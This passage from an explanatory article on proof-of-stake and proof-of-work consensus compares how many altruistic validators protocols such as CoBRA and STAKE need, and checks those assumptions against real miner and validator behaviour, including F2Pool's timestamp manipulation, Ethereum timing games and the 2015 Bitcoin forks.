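A cap of one deposit could slow a busy ledger, so CoBRA raises it when many validators support the same branch. Each validator counts how many different validators have signed blocks on its branch within the last Δ*. With 100 validators, the cap is one deposit for up to 75 signers. It rises to about 1.4 deposits at 76 signers and 2.1 at 84, and disappears at 85. In a large group, the cap disappears when about five sixths of the validators have signed.

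At least 19 of any 85 signers must be altruists, because the coalition has at most 66 members. Those 19 are more than half of the 34 altruists and will not sign a conflicting block, so no other branch can reach 85 signers. The coalition can therefore have at most one branch without a cap.

Avarikioti and colleagues checked how often real validators reach this threshold. They counted the signers of one million consecutive blocks on Cosmos, a proof-of-stake blockchain that adds a block about every six seconds, so the sample covers about ten weeks. The share of signers exceeded five sixths in more than 99% of the blocks.

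The longest stretch below the threshold was 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. At the median daily volume of $17 million, users transfer about $180,000 in that time. The smallest deposit of any active validator was about $470,000, so the ordinary cap would have been enough on average, though a single payment of $1 million would have had to wait.

For Ethereum, they cite a tracking website, consulted in September 2024, that showed daily average participation consistently above 99%. This is weaker evidence because an average does not show how many blocks reached the five-sixths threshold. With an average of 99%, up to 6% of blocks could have fallen below it.

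These figures suggest that the cap would seldom delay payments under normal conditions. They are weak evidence of how many validators are altruistic, because voting costs almost nothing and earns a reward, so a rational validator would also vote. They also don't show how many would keep voting if someone paid them to stop. In a group of 100, just 16 silent validators would restore the cap.

### Two protocols that need only a third

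The table compares how many altruists different protocols need among 100 participants. Everyone who is neither Byzantine nor altruistic is rational.

| Protocol | Network | Altruists needed with 20 Byzantine | Altruists needed with 33 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quorum of 67, unlimited loot** | Partially synchronous | 67 | 67 |
| **TRAP, original conditions** | Partially synchronous | 54 | 67 |
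| **Quorum of n − t** | Partially synchronous | 41 | 67 |
| **CoBRA** | Synchronous | 34 | 34 |
| **STAKE** | Partially synchronous, but splits usually fail | 34 | 34 |

The later correction to TRAP would reduce both of its figures to about 44, though still only for a single decision.

STAKE's claim to need only 34 altruists under partial synchrony appears to contradict the theorems in *CoBRA*. Naderi and Gramoli attribute the difference to their rule that each participant's deposit must be at least a certain fraction of its liquid funds. The second theorem assumes no such minimum.

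STAKE does depend on that limit. In the earlier example with bribes, where a double spend succeeds 1% of the time, a participant with $1 million in liquid funds needs a deposit of just over $10,000. If the same participant had $100 million, the average loot would be $1 million, and that deposit would no longer deter the participant.

But limiting liquid funds does not get around the first theorem. With 33 Byzantine and 34 altruistic participants, t is almost twice h/2, and the attack in the proof is profitable however little the attackers steal, because they withdraw their deposits before anyone detects them. STAKE avoids this result only by also assuming that attempts to split the network usually fail, whereas the theorem lets the attacker keep the network split for as long as necessary. Avarikioti and colleagues leave for future work the case where the network splits only with some probability,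 but note that a protocol would then have to keep the average gain from an attack below the deposit. STAKE's condition has this form.

CoBRA and STAKE both keep the possible gain from an attack small relative to deposits. CoBRA limits how much the ledger finalises before a conflict would have been detected, so it doesn't need to limit validators' wealth. STAKE limits how much participants own, which is harder to check. Naderi and Gramoli suggest that smart contracts could enforce this limit on regulated blockchains, where validators must meet certain conditions before opening an account. But their model assumes that nobody can tell whether two accounts belong to the same participant, so a participant could satisfy the limit with one account and keep most of its coins in another.

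The only information CoBRA needs is the value of the payments in each block. This value is easy to determine when people pay in the blockchain's own coins, but difficult when a smart contract transfers other tokens or digital collectibles. Avarikioti and colleagues suggest that senders state an estimated value. A recipient who disagrees with the estimate can wait 2Δ*, or until enough validators have signed to remove the cap.

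## Checking the assumed mix against what miners and validators have done

To judge whether an assumed mix of types is realistic, an analyst needs cases in which participants could earn more by breaking the rules or neglecting their work. Participation figures like those from Cosmos and Ethereum are not enough.

### Miners who falsified their timestamps

Ethereum used proof of work until September 2022. The difficulty of each block's puzzle depended partly on the gap between its timestamp and the previous block's. The difficulty dropped by one step when the gap reached nine seconds, and by another at 18. If two blocks competed for the same place, miners chose the more difficult one.

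Yaish, Stern and Zohar showed in *Uncle Maker* (2023) how to exploit this rule. Suppose a rival publishes a block with a gap of 12 seconds. The attacker mines a replacement and falsely claims a gap of 8 seconds. The replacement counts as slightly more difficult, so it displaces the rival's block. One version of the attack is risk-free, because the attacker is as likely to succeed as to find a block honestly.

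According to the public ledger, F2Pool, Ethereum's second-largest mining pool, produced no blocks with a gap divisible by nine. Blocks arrive at random, every 13 seconds on average, so about 7% should have had such a gap. The chance of finding none among 100 blocks is less than one in 2,000. Yaish and colleagues conclude that F2Pool carried out the attack for two years before anyone noticed. They also identify another miner who used a more aggressive version.

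In CryptoSlate's *Researchers say they discovered consensus level attack on Ethereum* (2022), Yaish said that each successful attack earned F2Pool 14% more in block rewards, plus the transaction fees in the block. The pool's total income rose by less than 14%.

F2Pool's conduct fits the rational type well. Its co-founder Chun Wang did not deny it and replied, "We respect the *consensus* as is", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Researchers identify an attack strategy actively being used*. He meant that other computers accepted the blocks as valid. But an altruistic participant runs the prescribed program, which records the real time, even if others would accept a false time.

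The other large pools are harder to classify. They did not take a risk-free gain, but perhaps only because they had not discovered it. Ethereum abandoned proof of work about a month after the attack became public, which left little time to see who would copy the attack. Several smaller blockchains still use the old rules, so an analyst could look for the missing timestamps there.

### Validators who delay their blocks

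Ethereum now divides time into 12-second slots and assigns one validator to propose a block in each. The proposer should publish at the start of the slot, and the other validators vote by the fourth second. A proposer who waits a little can collect more maximum extractable value (MEV), the extra profit from choosing and ordering the transactions in a block.

Most proposers leave this work to specialised companies called builders, who bid for the right to fill the block. Intermediaries called relays pass on the bids. *Time is Money* (2023) analysed over 150 million bids from one relay, made in March and April 2023, and found that they rose by about 0.0065 ether (Ethereum's coin) for each second of waiting. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (2023) found that the potential gains from waiting are large enough to motivate validators to delay, and its simulations suggest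 that only long delays would disrupt consensus.

*Time is Money* concludes that proposers in early 2023 were not yet delaying on purpose, although they signed late, typically 0.77 seconds into the slot. The signing process took 0.42 seconds, measured from when a proposer asked for a bid to when it returned its signature. This was about three quarters of the delay after the winning bid became available. Large companies such as Coinbase and Kraken were especially slow, perhaps because they keep their keys on secure remote machines.

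That soon changed. Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, an author of *Time is Money*, said in a call that dataalways transcribed in *Timing Games* that proposers were starting to delay blocks to earn more MEV. *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* shows that blocks from the staking company Kiln appeared later and later, and that more validators missed them and voted for the previous block instead.

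Chorus One, another company that runs validators, has published its own experiments. Natale (2025), in *Timing Games on Solana*, reports that on the Solana blockchain, delays aimed at transaction fees raised total rewards by 1.19%, and delays combined with other optimisations raised them by 3.0%. Natale also describes an Ethereum pilot in which Chorus One deliberately asked relays for bids late.

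The gain per validator is small. With about 1.07 million validators, each proposes roughly 2.5 blocks a year. If the 2023 estimate still holds, an extra second of delay brings one validator about 0.016 ether a year, or 0.05% of its 32-ether deposit. The owner of a single validator might not bother to change any settings for that amount. A company with 10,000 validators would gain 160 ether, worth more than $570,000 at the price in early 2025.

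More recent data show how many operators are late, but not why. ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) scored operators by the median arrival time of their blocks during one week in January 2026. It classed 297 as faster than average, 138 as normal and 18 as "suspect", meaning more than two standard deviations later than the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about ten of the 453 would be classed as suspect anyway. The score is also relative, so if every operator waited an extra second, no classification would change.

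Being late also sometimes costs the proposer money. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* examined 21 months of Ethereum data up to 2026. The network discarded 1.17% of the blocks in the first slot of each 32-slot period, compared with 0.16% in other slots. Proposers had built about 62% of the discarded first-slot blocks without a relay, compared with 11% of the first-slot blocks that survived.

The exchange Upbit accounted for about 18% of the discarded first-slot blocks, and lost 31% of its own first-slot blocks. A commenter on the study suspects that Upbit asks relays for bids, waits, finds them below its minimum and only then starts to build a block. This looks more like a bad configuration than a profitable strategy. ethPandaOps gives Upbit a normal score, perhaps because a median hides occasional failures.

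### Blocks that miners did not check in July 2015

The verifier's dilemma predicts that miners will skip checks to save time. In July 2015, Bitcoin was introducing a stricter signature format. Upgraded miners were to reject old-version blocks once 950 of the latest 1,000 blocks signalled support. Miners reached that threshold early on 4 July.

Soon afterwards BTC Nuggets, a small miner that had not upgraded, produced an invalid block. That was expected, and the other miners should have ignored it. But miners with roughly half of the network's mining power were building on new blocks without fully checking them, although they had signalled that they would enforce the new rule. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, F2Pool added four blocks to the invalid one and AntPool added one.

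This fork lasted an hour and 40 minutes. A second one, on 5 July, lasted nearly two hours and contained three blocks, so miners lost nine blocks in all. Several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income. Nobody found a double spend in the first fork. Up-to-date versions of the main Bitcoin program rejected the invalid blocks throughout, but simpler wallets could show payments as confirmed when they were not. Bitcoin's developers asked the pools to resume checking blocks in full and advised users of simpler wallets to wait for 30 extra blocks before trusting a payment.

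The miners' motive is fairly clear. A short summary of a new block can reach a miner several seconds before the miner has received and checked the whole block. A miner that builds on the summary avoids wasting those seconds, but it does not yet know which transactions the previous block contains, so it usually leaves its own block empty. All five blocks that F2Pool and AntPool added were empty, which suggests that the pools had skipped the checks.

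In *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (2015), the developer Gregory Maxwell wrote that developers already knew this kind of failure was possible. A week later, developers debated whether the losses would lead miners to check blocks. Nathan Wilcox argued that miners' incentive to skip checks weakened the network. Garzik (2015) replied in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* that the miners had been punished with lost income.

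A rough calculation suggests the punishment may not have been enough to deter pools. Suppose a pool has 20% of the mining power and saves ten seconds per block by skipping checks. It then finds about half a block more per day, so it makes up for four lost blocks in just over eight days. Unless invalid blocks appear more often than about once every eight days, a rational pool will go back to skipping checks.

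### What slashing records can show about Byzantine participants

Slashing records can help in counting Byzantine participants because each entry rests on signed proof, but the signatures look the same whether an operator accidentally ran a backup machine alongside the main one or deliberately tried to fork the ledger. The keys involved can help distinguish the two, because an accident usually involves one operator's keys, whereas a fork requires conflicting votes from more than a third of validators.

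Careless operators and attackers both count towards t, but distinguishing them helps in estimating how large t could become. If separate mistakes affect 1% of validators each year, they will rarely affect a third of validators at once, but a coordinated attack or a bug in widely used software could.

The records also omit validators that stay silent, delay messages or leave out somebody's transactions, as well as attackers waiting for a better opportunity, because none of them signs anything contradictory. A low slashing rate is therefore compatible with a large t. *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?* reports that Ethereum discarded about 23% of its blocks on 31 March 2026, the only such day in 21 months. The figure alone does not show whether the cause was an attack, a bug or a network failure.

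Successful attacks are easier to identify. *Rationality-proof consensus* mentions a double spend on Bitcoin Gold that may have cost an exchange $18.6 million, and a selfish-mining attack on the smaller coin Monacoin that cost another exchange $90,000. Whether these attackers count as rational or Byzantine depends on whether the analyst's utility function includes profit from theft. The paper also cites a software bug that credited two addresses with 92.2 billion bitcoins each, which shows that causes other than participants' incentives can do great damage.

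### Looking for altruists

Unpaid work is one possible sign of altruism. Thousands of people run Bitcoin nodes that do no mining, paying for electricity and bandwidth without earning rewards. These nodes helped contain the forks of July 2015 by rejecting invalid blocks. But their owners may just want to check their own incoming payments. The nodes also have no mining power, so an analyst cannot count them among the h altruistic participants in a proof about miners.

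A better test is whether participants pass up money. Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein (2026), in *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participant Altruism*, applied it to the 600,115 validators who proposed a block between January and April 2025. They removed everyone who showed signs of putting income ahead of fairness to users and decentralisation:

| Who remains | Share of proposers |
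|---|---|
| **Never published a block through a known relay** | 7.87% |
| **And shares no reward address with a relay user** | 2.14% |
| **And is not paid through a smart contract** | 1.96% |
| **And has a reward address to which no builder promised payment** | 1.82% |
| **And included no transactions hidden from the public network** | 1.36% |

The last group contains 8,155 validators. Of these, 3,814 also ordered transactions strictly by the fees offered, which leaves little room for manipulation.

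Several proposals to stop censorship on Ethereum assume that a randomly chosen committee will include at least one altruist who insists on adding a censored transaction. If 9% of validators were altruistic, a committee of 16 would have a 78% chance of including one. If 1.36% are, the chance is only about 20%. At that share, a committee needs 128 members for a chance of about 83% and roughly 340 for 99%.

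Spiesberger and colleagues call 1.36% an upper bound, partly because one owner may use several reward addresses that look unrelated. The observation period was also short, and validators who never used a relay typically proposed only one block in those four months. A profit-seeking validator may build its only block itself because the bids are too low, and so can look altruistic.

However, the figure is an upper bound only under their definition of altruism. A validator who buys blocks from a builder gives up control over their contents but still votes according to the rules, and might refuse any bribe to sign two conflicting blocks. CoBRA relies on altruists both to prevent forks and to include every valid transaction. The 1.36% is a serious warning about transaction inclusion, but it is little evidence of how many validators would help prevent forks.

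The definition also depends on what the protocol prescribes. Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade makes buying blocks from builders part of the protocol. A validator that has done this for years would then be following the rules, though its willingness to censor for money would not have changed.

### Why obedience fits more than one type

A validator that runs the default software may be altruistic, but it may also just not have bothered to change anything. It may fear that an attack would lower the coin's price, or it may have calculated correctly that following the protocol pays best. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* counts people as honest if they are unable or unwilling to change the code.

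In the data from Spiesberger and colleagues, 12.5% of the oldest validators still active are in the group that may be altruistic, compared with fewer than 0.2% of recent ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people who joined before there was much to gain ignore incentives. But those people also set up their software before builders were common, and may never have changed it. Most reward addresses in the group are each used by only one validator, and people with one validator have the least to gain from new software.

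To separate the explanations, an analyst needs to see what happens when circumstances change:

| Explanation | What an analyst should see |
|---|---|
| **Altruism** | The participant keeps obeying after a deviation becomes profitable, easy and well known. |
| **Inertia** | It deviates when someone offers a ready-made program or changes the default settings. |
| **Fear of a price fall** | It deviates in ways the public will not notice, or after insuring itself against a fall. |
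| **Correct calculation** | It deviates soon after the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. |

The history of delayed blocks is a natural experiment of this kind. In early 2023, validators were passing up money they could have earned by delaying their blocks. *Time is Money* suggested that they did not yet know about the gain or were respecting a social norm, and warned that neither would last. Professional operators then began to delay blocks, as we would expect if ignorance or inertia, rather than altruism, had held them back. Prompt publication is now stronger evidence of altruism than it was in 2023, especially for operators who run thousands of validators.

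Evidence of intention also helps. A proposer who asks for bids late has probably chosen to wait, while one who asks on time but returns its signature late probably has slow equipment. Validators can also set their software to build blocks themselves unless a builder offers a minimum amount. A validator who sets that minimum at 0.05 ether will give up control of the block for that amount, but not for 0.01 ether.

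### How types change as the stakes rise

Such a validator behaves altruistically below its price and rationally above it. The BAR model gives each participant a fixed type, so an analyst has to decide what stakes the label refers to. Suppose none of 100 validators is Byzantine, and they would break the rules for the following gains, after subtracting any penalties:

| Smallest gain for which they deviate | Validators | Altruists left once that gain is on offer |
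|---|---|---|
| **1 coin** | 40 | 60 |
| **100 coins** | 30 | 30 |
| **10,000 coins** | 20 | 10 |
| **No amount** | 10 | 10 |

CoBRA requires 34 altruists among 100 validators. That requirement is met when the possible gain is 1 coin but not when it reaches 100 coins. An analyst who had only seen validators turn down small gains would count 60 altruists and consider the protocol secure.

Observations of small gains can also make participants seem more willing to cause serious harm than they are. A second of delay earns about $23 per block at the early 2025 price and harms others only slightly, so a company may see it as ordinary business. The same company might refuse to join a theft worth millions because it would expect customers to leave and victims to sue. An anonymous validator has less to fear from either. Estimates of k, the number of rational participants, therefore apply only to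 deviations with profit, harm and legal risk similar to those observed.
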